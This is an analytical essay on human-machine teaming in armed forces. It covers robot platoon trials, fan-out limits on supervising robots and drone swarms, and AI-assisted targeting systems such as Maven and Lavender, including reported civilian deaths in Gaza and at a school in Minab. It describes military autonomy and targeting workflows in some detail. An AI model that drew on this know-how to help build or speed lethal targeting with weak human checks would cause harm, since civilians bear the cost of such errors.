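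According to Young and Winstead, the air section had "tremendous success" and destroyed whole platoons and armoured vehicles before soldiers fired a shot. The ground robots drew fire away from people. Young and Winstead give no counts of casualties, losses or missions and describe no comparable attacks without robots. Even counts would be hard to interpret, because the platoon added 18 soldiers and several heavy weapons to the units it supported, and that many extra soldiers with ordinary mortars and machine guns would also have helped.

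The most informative finding was that soldiers in the lead rifle platoon often opened fire too early, before the robots could absorb the first contact. Young and Winstead treat this as a problem of tempo and do not explain why it happened. The soldiers may have doubted that the robots would deal with the enemy, or they may have fired on seeing a target because infantry training teaches them to. Practice alongside the robots might cure distrust, but a habit of shooting first would need a new drill. In either case, firing too early would stop the team from operating as designed, even if the robots worked perfectly.

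Other problems came from the equipment. Radios, drones and robots could jam one another unless commanders planned who used which frequency. Batteries limited when the robots could fight, and ground robots could not go far from their operators. A drone acting as a radio relay extended their range, so Young and Winstead want an extra aircraft just for that. But an enemy who shot down the relay could cut the platoon off from several robots at once.

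### What the Army changed afterwards

The U.S. Army's *Year in Review* reports that soldiers again fought alongside robots when Project Convergence returned to California in March 2025, but it gives no results. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* reports that the 2026 event ended a ten-month effort to develop prototype command software. Its director, Lieutenant General Michael McCurry, said at the event that "technology speeds decision-making but does not change how we fight".

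*How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) summarises the argument of two retired soldiers, Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, that a single robotic system matters little, but that enough of them, doing enough jobs, would change how a whole brigade fights. Their view differs from McCurry's, but McCurry was talking about command software, so both views can be right. If Rowland and Hester are right about scale, trials with one platoon cannot show how robots will affect an army.

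The Army has also changed the kind of robot it wants. Small drones with explosive warheads made it doubtful that an expensive ground vehicle would survive, and the Army turned to what one official called "trivial mass", meaning cheap machines it can afford to lose. Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Army Is Building Its Autonomy Enterprise From the Integration Up* adds that separate offices had been buying air, ground and command systems, leaving units to make them work together.

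Cheap robots make the supply of operators more important. If an army crewed 100 robots at the same ratio as the 2024 platoon crewed its eight, it would need about 175 people. Buying more robots therefore helps only if each one needs much less attention.

The Washington Times (2026) reported that by February 2026 the Army was testing robots in three divisions and an engineer brigade. That month Fort Benning (formerly Fort Moore) ran the first course for officers and sergeants who will lead robot-equipped units, a three-week pilot (Murnin, 2026, *Fort Benning trains Army leaders to integrate robotic and autonomous systems*). In October the Army created a job for robotics technicians who will advise commanders on using autonomous systems (Fletcher, 2026, *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare*). *Army creates new formations to test autonomous warfare* (Federal News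 Network, 2026) reported that more experimental units would follow.

Experiments have moved on to harder jobs. Oliverio reports that in August 2026, soldiers at Fort Bragg used autonomous trucks, drone swarms, mine detectors and robots carrying breaching equipment to open a path through obstacles. A person had to authorise use of the weapon on an anti-drone turret. The Army has hired four companies to build prototypes that can breach minefields under fire, and plans to assess the prototypes in early 2027.

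The Army still has time to field its first regular human-machine platoon in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. Its new command for autonomous systems has set priorities for fielding by fiscal 2028, including autonomous breaching and reconnaissance. The courses and the new job suggest that the Army expects to keep the robots, but they are not evidence that units with robots fight better.

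### Trusting an AI to fly

A soldier who distrusts a ground robot can watch it from behind cover, but a pilot who hands over the controls is still inside the aircraft. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started its Air Combat Evolution programme to increase pilots' trust in AI for air combat. The programme began with dogfighting, in which aircraft at close range try to get behind each other. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) explains that human pilots have to master these manoeuvres before more complicated missions, so the AI would too.

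In 2020 the best of the competing AI programs beat an expert pilot in a simulator. An AI later flew a modified F-16 on several sorties against simulated opponents, according to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024).

Although the programme was about trust, these well-known results measure how well the AI flew. The simulator contest set an AI against a person, so it could not show what the two would achieve together. A pilot who accepts that an AI won a simulated duel may still take back the controls at the first unexpected turn, or may stop watching it. To tell these reactions apart, researchers need records of what pilots do while the AI is flying.

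*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) re-analyses earlier flights of a two-seat light aircraft to trace how the trust of the people involved changed over time. A safety pilot on board could switch off the autopilot and take the stick. These takeovers are a useful measure because they record decisions rather than opinions. But a pilot may take over out of distrust or because of a real hazard, and a count alone cannot distinguish the two. The original flights were also designed to develop and demonstrate the autopilot, not to study trust.

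Dogfighting has another weakness as a way for pilots to learn how far to trust an AI. It is largely a problem of geometry, and a pilot can see within seconds whether the AI is gaining on its opponent. Most air combat now takes place beyond visual range, where the critical choices include when to use radar and when to fire missiles. As with the plans that Pfaff discusses, a pilot may never learn whether another choice would have been better. Pilots who come to trust an AI in dogfights could therefore also trust it with decisions it has not been shown to make well.

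### Drones that fly with fighters

The US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft are semi-autonomous jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. They steer themselves, and a person gives them tasks. In a training scenario in Florida, the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyrie drones from the cockpit, according to Air Combat Command's *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms*. The command says the flight reduced pilots' workload and improved their situation awareness, but it gives no figures.

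It also gives no baseline for the lower workload. A pilot directing two drones has more to do than one directing none, unless the drones take over work such as searching for the enemy. The claim is easier to believe if the comparison is with older controls that needed more attention. Air &amp; Space Forces Magazine's *‘Kill More, Die Less’* quotes a similar statement from 2025, also without a baseline, that workload had fallen far enough for pilots to use the drones "really, really effectively".

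The Air Force has since handed the aircraft to the people who would use them in war. In April 2026 its Experimental Operations Unit flew the YFQ-44A, one of two prototype designs, from Edwards Air Force Base in California. The unit's commander said that a "warfighter", not an engineer or test pilot, controlled the aircraft on every sortie, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force's Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*. Edwards Air Force Base's *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise* (2026) notes that the unit worked alongside the base's test wing. By July, a second exercise had followed at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, according to the U.S. Air Force (2026).

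Ordinary operators are a better guide than test pilots to how the aircraft will perform in service, because test pilots are unusually skilled and know the prototype well. Neither exercise has produced public data on workload or mistakes. In 2026, Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* reported that the aircraft were flying but not yet fielded, and described getting operators to trust them as harder than building them. In 2025 the Air Force expected them to join the fighter fleet by the end of the decade.

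### How many machines can one person supervise?

The standard estimate is called fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working usefully while its operator ignores it. Interaction time is how long the operator must spend on it before it can be left alone again. The formula is:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

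Suppose a ground robot can drive for 60 seconds without help and then needs 15 seconds of attention. While it drives, the operator can attend to four other robots for 15 seconds each before the first one needs help again. The operator can therefore run 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5 robots, where the "+ 1" is the robot that has the operator's attention. A robot that someone must steer all the time has a neglect time of about zero, so its fan-out is one.

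Each robot in this example takes up a fifth of the operator's attention, so an operator with nothing else to do can handle five. If flying takes 60% of a fighter pilot's attention, the remaining 40% is enough for two.

The estimate is usually too high because neither quantity stays fixed. Interaction time grows with the number of robots. Olsen and Wood explain in *Fan-out* that an operator has to notice which robot needs help, recall what it was doing, solve its problem and enter a command. The first two steps take longer when there are more robots to track.

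Neglect time depends on the operator as well as the robot. Olsen and Wood first measured how long simulated robots could run by themselves, and found that these times overestimated how long people left them alone. Users often redirected a robot before it got stuck. They also gave it shorter journeys than it could manage, because they did not trust it to get around small obstacles.

The table applies both effects to the invented robot.

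| Situation | Time left alone | Attention per visit | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's full ability | 60 seconds | 15 seconds | 5 |
| Operator distrusts it and steps in early | 30 seconds | 15 seconds | 3 |
| Operator needs longer to recall each robot's situation | 60 seconds | 25 seconds | 3.4 |
| Both | 30 seconds | 25 seconds | 2.2 |

*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) adds the operator's judgement to the model of fan-out, the number of robots one person can manage. It separates how long a robot can operate by itself from how long its operator thinks it can. The robot's real ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and the number a person manages falls further below that limit as the operator's estimate becomes less accurate. An operator who trusts a robot too little wastes attention on it, while one who trusts it too much leaves it idle. In the study's experiment, the two most common older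 models both overestimated fan-out.

Measured fan-out, the number of robots one person can manage at once, is modest when the person directs them one by one. In a search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 2.30 for robots that could plan and 1.66 for robots that could not. These figures imply that each planning robot took about 43% of a person's attention and each of the others about 60%. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that performance in Olsen and Wood's simulations levelled off at about eight robots. The British trials of 2016, in which operators managed four or five undemanding systems, fall between these results.

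### One commander, a hundred robots

DARPA's OFFSET programme tried to get past this limit by having people command robots in groups. Its swarms mixed small drones and wheeled robots and operated in mock towns on Army training grounds. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) answers "Yes!", based on the final exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes the work of another OFFSET team, which aimed to put more than 150 vehicles under one operator.

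The swarm commander in Adams and colleagues' system wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town. The commander could point to a building and order a "Surveil" tactic, and software then chose suitable vehicles nearby, planned their routes and replaced drones whose batteries ran low. One mission opened with a plan of eight tactics, each using several vehicles. The commander was supervising only a handful of tasks at that point, well within the range of the fan-out studies, but each task had more machines assigned to it.

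Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and an algorithm turned these into a workload score every five seconds. Of 12,181 scores, 377 counted as overload, which is 3.1% (the paper gives 3.2%). Overload was more common in some periods. It accounted for 16% of the scores during the 35 minutes when important visitors watched the swarm.

The longest overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. The radio network had been failing, the control software had crashed, and the team had fallen back on only 30 simulated vehicles, so an oversized swarm was not the cause. On the last day, two commanders shared the largest swarm, with 140 real vehicles in the launch area, and the one the researchers monitored had no overload. The network also failed repeatedly that day, so the comparison is imperfect. Even so, the number of robots was a poor guide to the commander's workload.

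The commanders explained why in their comments. One felt "red lined" when they could not rely on the software to choose vehicles, because picking them by hand left no attention for anything else. When a swarm's automation fails, the operator has to supervise dozens of separate robots, which nobody can do. An army that plans for one operator per hundred machines needs to know what that operator will do during such a failure.

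The workload scores are uncertain. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers could not measure visual workload, although they describe the job as heavily dependent on vision. Instead they used an average from a model of one person supervising one large drone, so the scores could not reflect moments when the commander had too much to look at. Stress probably raised other scores by quickening the commander's heartbeat and breathing. The two errors work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which was larger.

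A normal workload score also does not mean the commander knew what was going on. On one occasion the team kept giving orders while the vehicles' reported positions were at least half a minute out of date. "We were flying blind," one commander said. The team had decided earlier that live video was of little use because the pictures were poor and vehicles often lost contact, so the commander relied on icons. The icons were dependable in the exercise because printed tags that cameras could easily read stood in for enemies, bombs and civilians. Adams and colleagues accept that a system that had to recognise real objects would make more mistakes and could increase the workload.

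The claim that one human supervised the swarm also needs qualifying. One person entered the commands, but another team member sometimes told the commander which tactics to issue, so the judgement was partly shared. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety hazards, revived "neutralised" drones and ran the software that passed on orders. Both commanders had spent four years developing the system, so a soldier with a few weeks' training might not do as well.

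Controlling robots as a group may not entirely remove the strain of handling more of them. *From One to Many* (2024) found that when more robots in a swarm were active, people rated a task as harder, particularly in longer sessions, and became more emotionally aroused. The study concerns how the task felt, so it does not show that larger swarms led to worse decisions.

### Demonstrations and tests

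A test has to be able to show that something does not work, or that an older method works better. By that standard, most of these events were demonstrations that something can work, though some had features of a test.

| Event | Comparison | Electronic conditions | Published measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, 2020 | AI against an expert pilot | Simulator | Result for the AI alone |
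| OFFSET final exercise, 2021 | No comparison group | Accidental network failures, no enemy jamming reported | Workload of two developers |
| Project Convergence, 2024 | None reported | Live opposing force, no enemy jamming reported | None, only written lessons |
| Project Convergence, 2025 | None reported | None reported | None |
| Fighters with two drones each | None reported | None reported | None, only a claim of lower workload |
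| YFQ-44A exercises, 2026 | None reported | None reported | None |
| Fort Bragg breaching trial, 2026 | None reported | Anti-drone equipment, no enemy jamming reported | None |

Results from allied forces are even scarcer. British, German and Dutch units joined the American experimental company in trials at Fort Moore before Project Convergence 2024, but Young and Winstead mention only that the allied units gave feedback on prototypes.

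The 2024 exercise came closest to a military test because its opposing force could win. But a single exercise is too short to show whether an opponent who meets robots repeatedly would learn to hold fire until the soldiers appear, which would defeat the purpose of sending machines first.

The lack of reported jamming is the more serious gap. Jamming shortens the time a robot can be left alone and lengthens each attempt to command it. If it halved the time alone and doubled the command time for the robot in the worked example, fan-out would fall from five to two. An operator with five robots would then have to abandon three or leave them to act on their last orders.

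## What AI-assisted targeting in real wars shows

In war, unlike in trials, the enemy adapts and officers are accountable for the people killed. But wars have no comparison group, and armed forces keep most of the records secret. The best-documented cases of people and machines misjudging a target together predate the current generation of AI. They are well documented because official inquiries published what the systems displayed and what the crews did.

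### An airliner and two friendly jets

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter diving towards the ship. About seven minutes after take-off they fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board.

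The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, does not quite support Kahn and colleagues' account that the crew rejected a correct identification from the ship's Aegis combat system. Aegis could not tell what type of aircraft it was tracking, so people had to make that judgement. Its recorded data did fit an airliner, showing an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial route and transmitting a civilian code. But crew members called out that it was descending, and one reported a military code. According to the inquiry, this operator had probably picked up a signal from a military aircraft still at Bandar Abbas.

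The crew misread data to fit the attack they expected, and the inquiry pointed to stress and unconscious distortion of the data. This was not algorithm aversion because, by the inquiry's account, Aegis had not labelled the aircraft an airliner. The large screens made the misreading easier because they did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to work it out from successive altitude readings. The mistake was avoidable, since the captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had judged the same aircraft harmless, although the Sides was not fighting gunboats at the time.

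On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery's software classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired and killed both airmen. The British inquiry found several causes, including a fault in the Tornado's identification equipment and software criteria for classifying missiles that were too broad. The crew could not check the wider air picture because the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

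On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that its software had misidentified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution, and the system fired because it was set to do so automatically.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted in 2005 that real targets had been rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot units faced nine ballistic missile attacks. If the software misclassified only one friendly sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would be for friendly aircraft. A crew trained mostly on real attacks would have no reason to expect so many false alarms.

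### From sensor to approved target

Unlike Aegis and Patriot, which deal with objects already in the air, the Maven Smart System helps a force decide what to attack. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone video, which Google left in 2018 after employees protested. The software company Palantir took over the work, according to Defense One (2026).

A target passes through Maven in roughly these steps:

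1. Drones, satellites, radars and written reports supply data, and computer vision marks objects that might be vehicles, weapons or people.
2. The software combines these detections on one display. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents.
3. A user moves a possible target into a "workflow", a queue in which staff examine it.
4. The software suggests which targets matter most and how to hit them, taking account of fuel and munitions.
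5. A commander approves or rejects the strike.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) compares choosing from the software's suggestions to ordering from a food-delivery app. ABC 17 News reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the queue in a Palantir video in March 2026 and said the work had previously taken eight or nine separate systems. Combining them saves time even if the software's judgement is no better, because nobody has to copy coordinates from one screen to another. It also means the people who did the copying lose a chance to notice that something looks odd.

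The best-known claim for Maven is that 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps used it to match a much larger targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq War. Kahn and colleagues put that cell's support staff at more than 2,000 and add that the corps cut the time needed to target accurately by a factor of 100. But the corps derived its result from exercises, whereas the 2003 cell was fighting a war with the poorer satellites and communications of two decades earlier. The count of 20 also leaves out analysts whose work the cell uses. Albergotti describes thousands of them, who study satellite photographs and build target lists years before a conflict. Finally, the comparison includes no error rate.

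Figures on accuracy are scarce. Air Force Times cites 2024 data in which Maven was right about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. In the earlier model of a two-way choice, an analyst who is right 84% of the time would gain from Maven's advice only by accepting it more than 3.5 times as readily when it is right as when it is wrong. The software may have improved in the two years since. Even at 60% accuracy, it could be useful for searching thousands of images that nobody would otherwise look at, if a person checked whatever it found.

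A 2019 strike shows how much can depend on that examination. During the American raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the attack killed two men and maimed a third, who says they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. If he is right, the software detected the vehicle correctly, but people wrongly inferred within minutes that it was an enemy vehicle because it was near the raid.

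### Twenty seconds per name in Gaza

Israel has used the Gospel system in Gaza to recommend buildings and other structures as targets, and the Lavender system to rate people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), said in 2023 that the IDF used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war a new system produced 100 a day, of which Israel attacked half.

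Most of what outsiders believe about Lavender comes from Yuval Abraham's April 2024 article in +972 Magazine, which drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% correct, after which the army approved general use of the list. Officers then spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. One said that a human added nothing except a stamp of approval.

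The IDF disputes this. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, denies that it is a list of people the military may attack, and says that analysts must examine each target independently. According to the Israeli account, lawyers, engineers and senior intelligence officers also revise proposed targets in a "target room", and only a commander can decide to strike. Kahn and colleagues partly agree with the IDF. Citing later reporting, they say the claim that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike is probably wrong, and they attribute the outcomes to the confidence levels that commanders accepted.

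Both accounts could be partly true, because the 20 seconds may have covered only the check of the name, while someone else spent longer on the location and expected civilian harm before the bombing was approved. But that later work would not correct a mistaken name if everyone assumed the list was right. Just Security cites reporting that operators often treated Lavender's recommendations as human decisions. If 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, the list contained about 3,700 people who did not belong on it, and checking that each target was male would remove only the women among them.

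The length of the checks has received more attention than it deserves. At 20 seconds each, 60 names take 20 minutes, so lack of time alone is a poor explanation for such short checks. From the officers' account, it seems the army had decided that further checking was unnecessary. More time would not have helped much if the officer had no evidence except the software's rating. In the earlier model, if a person cannot tell right advice from wrong and accepts nearly all of it, the team is as accurate as the machine, about 90% here.

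*AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) argues from the Gaza reports that such systems can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions with legal consequences. The argument holds if the six officers in those reports described general practice. Six accounts are too few to establish that, and the IDF has not published records that would refute them.

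### A thousand targets in a day

The United States used Maven on a much larger scale in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that Maven helped the two countries strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and that the total reached 13,000 within a month. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, gives the same total over 38 days, or about 340 targets a day.

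People could have checked every target even at a thousand strikes in a day, or one every 86 seconds. If each target needed 15 minutes, 11 people working at any one time could have reviewed them all within the day, and many of the targets had been on American lists for years. The rate is more worrying later in a campaign, when a force has used up its prepared targets and has to find new ones while it fights. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (CENTCOM), was reportedly telling Washington that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted.

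Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory. Iran kept fighting after the 13,000 strikes, which shows that the number of targets is a poor measure of whether the human-machine team achieved its purpose. It does not show that the software chose badly, because a system for finding targets cannot determine whether hitting them will end a war.

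### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor gives the death toll as 156, including 120 children. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead, and Iranian state media reported 182.

The building had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security, it was fenced off, the watchtowers were removed and three public entrances were opened. A sports field and blue and pink walls were added later, and all of these changes were visible in public satellite images by 2026. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies CENTCOM with target data, still coded the building as part of the base, and CENTCOM officers reportedly used that coding to create the coordinates.

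The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, relaying the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst flagged the change in 2019, but in an intelligence tool with no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends on people typing entries in. Its replacement is years late. American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Nobody outside the inquiry knows whether CENTCOM carried it out.

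The software may also have given a warning that people overrode. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* cites three sources who said senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date. Two said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says the warnings appeared in the platform staff use to develop targets.

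If so, the commanders accepted a wrong target from their computers and ignored a correct alert about it. Automation bias is too simple an explanation, because much also depends on how many targets carried the same warning, which is not public. If only a few did, somebody could have looked at new pictures of each within hours. If most did, the warning gave little help in choosing which to recheck first, and checking them all would have meant a smaller or later opening attack. The commanders would then have been choosing between speed and accuracy on behalf of everyone below them.

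### Who blames what

Accounts of the AI's role have changed over the year. In March, former officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that human analysts were to blame. They said the compound was a "deliberate" target, which people choose in advance, and that AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets. Software that compared old and new satellite images might have caught the mistake. The same month, The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators were examining whether AI had contributed, and that Claude did not directly create targets but worked with Maven to identify points of interest.

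By autumn the emphasis had changed. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in the Pentagon's review blamed outdated imagery, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. Of these causes, the headline names only AI. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) relays another Bloomberg finding, that Maven recommended the school site as a target.

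These versions may be compatible. People could have put the building on a list years ago, Maven could have drawn on the list and ranked the entry highly, and commanders could have approved it without checking it again. The software would then have passed on an old human error. The remaining dispute is whether staff would have checked the entry more carefully if it had reached them without the software's recommendation.

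The Pentagon was still keeping its findings secret on 26 November, according to O'Connor. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and that a formal investigation had begun. Cohen's sources say that the investigator submitted a report to CENTCOM in April and that CENTCOM restricted access to it. They also say that nobody ordered the detailed intelligence review that almost always follows a notable strike. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace that review, and blamed the delay on failures going back years. President Trump said in July that old intelligence might have been responsible but doubted that there could be "a conclusive report".

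Newswav's *Congress calls for oversight following reports US military is using AI* reports Admiral Cooper as saying, about the use of AI in general, that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, published in September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike, The Next Web reported. These statements settle little, because a person can make the final decision on the basis of a bad recommendation, and software can work as its makers intended while passing on a false entry. Amodei's answer also suggests that a supplier may be unable to tell how a customer used its model in a particular attack.

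Critics made a similar point about final decisions at a hearing on military AI held on 16 September 2026 by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a forum of the US House of Representatives. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, because AI leaves less time to intervene, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists Feldstein and representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch among the witnesses. Feldstein has since added that small design flaws can have outsized effects because software now does so much of the work of combining intelligence.

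Minab only partly supports the argument about speed. The American military had at least six years to act on the analyst's note, and slower strikes would not have connected the databases. But the reported rush to supply targets removed the last chance to catch the error. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from false assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up such errors.

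CENTCOM has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. An automatic comparison with public maps would probably have flagged this school, which had its own website. But commanders reportedly bypassed other warnings, so this check can prevent a repeat only if someone has to resolve its warning before the strike goes ahead.

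### Why reluctant officers might approve almost everything

In the Israeli experiment, personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from software than when it came from a human officer. But the officers who spoke to +972 described approving nearly everything. The same person can do both, because a questionnaire leaves out most of what makes it hard to refuse.

Target quotas make it harder for officers to reject targets. Suppose a team must deliver 100 approved targets in a ten-hour shift. If it approves everything, it has six minutes for each. If it rejects half, it must examine 200, which leaves three minutes for each. Unless someone lowers the quota, the more targets a team rejects, the less time it has to examine each one. Israeli officers have told +972 that they felt their superiors judged them by the number of targets they produced. Participants in an experiment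 don't face this pressure, because they can reject every strike without having to work longer.

Approval rules have a more direct effect, because they bind even an officer who distrusts the software. Commanders also set the confidence score at which a name enters the list and how many civilian deaths they will accept. When they relax those limits, approvals rise even if nobody's opinion of the software changes.

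Fatigue probably adds to this, though the evidence is thinner. The experiments lasted minutes, while target staffs work long shifts for months. No public record links approvals to hours on duty, so nobody can yet say how much of the reported rubber-stamping came from exhaustion and how much from orders.

Leaks can also make bad practice look more common than it is. If 5% of officers worked in units that approved everything, and they were ten times as likely as other officers to contact a journalist, they would make up about a third of the journalist's sources. Official accounts have the opposite bias, since militaries have good reason to publicise the strikes that went well. In the Minab case, anonymous sources have variously blamed analysts, commanders, old databases and reliance on AI, and many of them probably have a career or a programme to protect. Their accounts are valuable for showing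 what happened at least once, but are a poor guide to how often it happens.

### Mistakes by people and mistakes in the procedure

One way to separate an individual's error from an organisation's is to imagine a careful, rested person in the same job, with the same information and orders. If that person would probably have avoided the mistake, the individual bears much of the responsibility. If not, retraining or replacing the individual will achieve little.

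| Case | What individuals did wrong | What the design or procedure did wrong |
|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Misread a climb as a descent and reported a false code | Large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing |
| Tornado, 2003 | Little, since the crew acted as trained | Broad missile criteria, training to trust the system, no view of the wider air picture |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Ordered launchers to "ready" without intending to fire | Automatic firing was switched on |
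| Lavender, from 2023 | Unclear | Reported order to accept a list with a known error rate of about 10% |
| Minab, 2026 | Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings | Unconnected databases, optional vetting |

The Tornado case is the clearest example of a faulty procedure. Any crew that followed its training would probably have fired, even if its members had no tendency to defer to machines.

The distinction depends on rank, however. Someone higher up set the rule that binds an operator, and may have known the error rate. At Minab, an officer preparing coordinates would have seen the missing check as ordinary procedure, but the commanders who reportedly waived it made a choice. An inquiry that concludes only that "the process failed" can therefore miss the people with the most influence over that process.

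### What the records leave out

Whether AI played a part in a strike is often not publicly known. After American air strikes in Iraq in 2024 that reportedly used AI and killed civilians, the US government said it could not determine whether AI had been involved, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, accept that outsiders without privileged access can hardly identify what an AI decision support system contributed to a particular use of force.

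Shabibi reports that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven arrived there in December 2017, and finds no evidence that the software reduced it. But the US government had loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia nine months earlier, and the number of strikes that Maven assisted is still classified. The statistics therefore can't show whether the rise came from the software, the new rules or both.

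Knowing which strikes used AI would still not be enough. Three hypothetical forces might each carry out 1,000 strikes and hit the wrong target in 40 of them.

| Force | Targets the software recommended | Wrong recommendations | Recommendations officers refused | Wrong ones among those refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1,500 | 540 | 500 | 500 |
| C | 1,500 | 60 | 500 | 20 |

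Three hypothetical forces could have the same 4% error rate for different reasons. In force A, officers approve all the software's advice. In force B, the software is poor, but officers catch 93% of its mistakes. In force C, officers refuse a third of the advice, but they refuse good and bad alike, so the error rate doesn't change. Journalists who counted craters and interviewed survivors would find the same result in all three places. To improve, force B would need better software, force C would need better-informed officers, and force A would need to give its officers a reason to refuse any advice.

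A log of the advice that officers received, followed and refused would distinguish force A from the others. Distinguishing B from C would also require investigating a sample of the refused targets to find out what had been there, because targets that are not struck get no post-strike inspection. The log would also need to record each officer's view before seeing the recommendation, since an officer who approves a strike may have been persuaded by the recommendation or may have reached the same view without it.

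## How long-term, everyday use of AI may change military thinking and skill

Targeting staffs are a small part of any armed force. Far more military people now use general-purpose chatbots for ordinary work, and many will probably do so for the rest of their careers. Hardly anyone has studied how this affects soldiers. Most of the evidence on lasting effects comes from civilians, and some of the best-known experiments lasted only minutes, so the results may not hold for soldiers.

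### Half a million daily users

In December 2025 the Pentagon introduced GenAI.mil, a portal that gives service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial language models. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal and that about 500,000 seemed to use it nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). He said that only about 80,000 had been using generative AI at the start of the second Trump administration. More than 100,000 people also use Maven, the targeting system.

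The portal first offered Google's Gemini. ChatGPT and Grok followed at the end of August, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The Pentagon also plans to put the most capable models on its secret and top-secret networks.

The user counts conflict. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a weekly figure that is higher than Mazol's total for everyone who has ever used the portal. One figure may be out of date, or the two figures may measure different things, such as accounts and people. The number of daily users matters more than either figure for lasting effects, because trying a chatbot once does not erode a skill.

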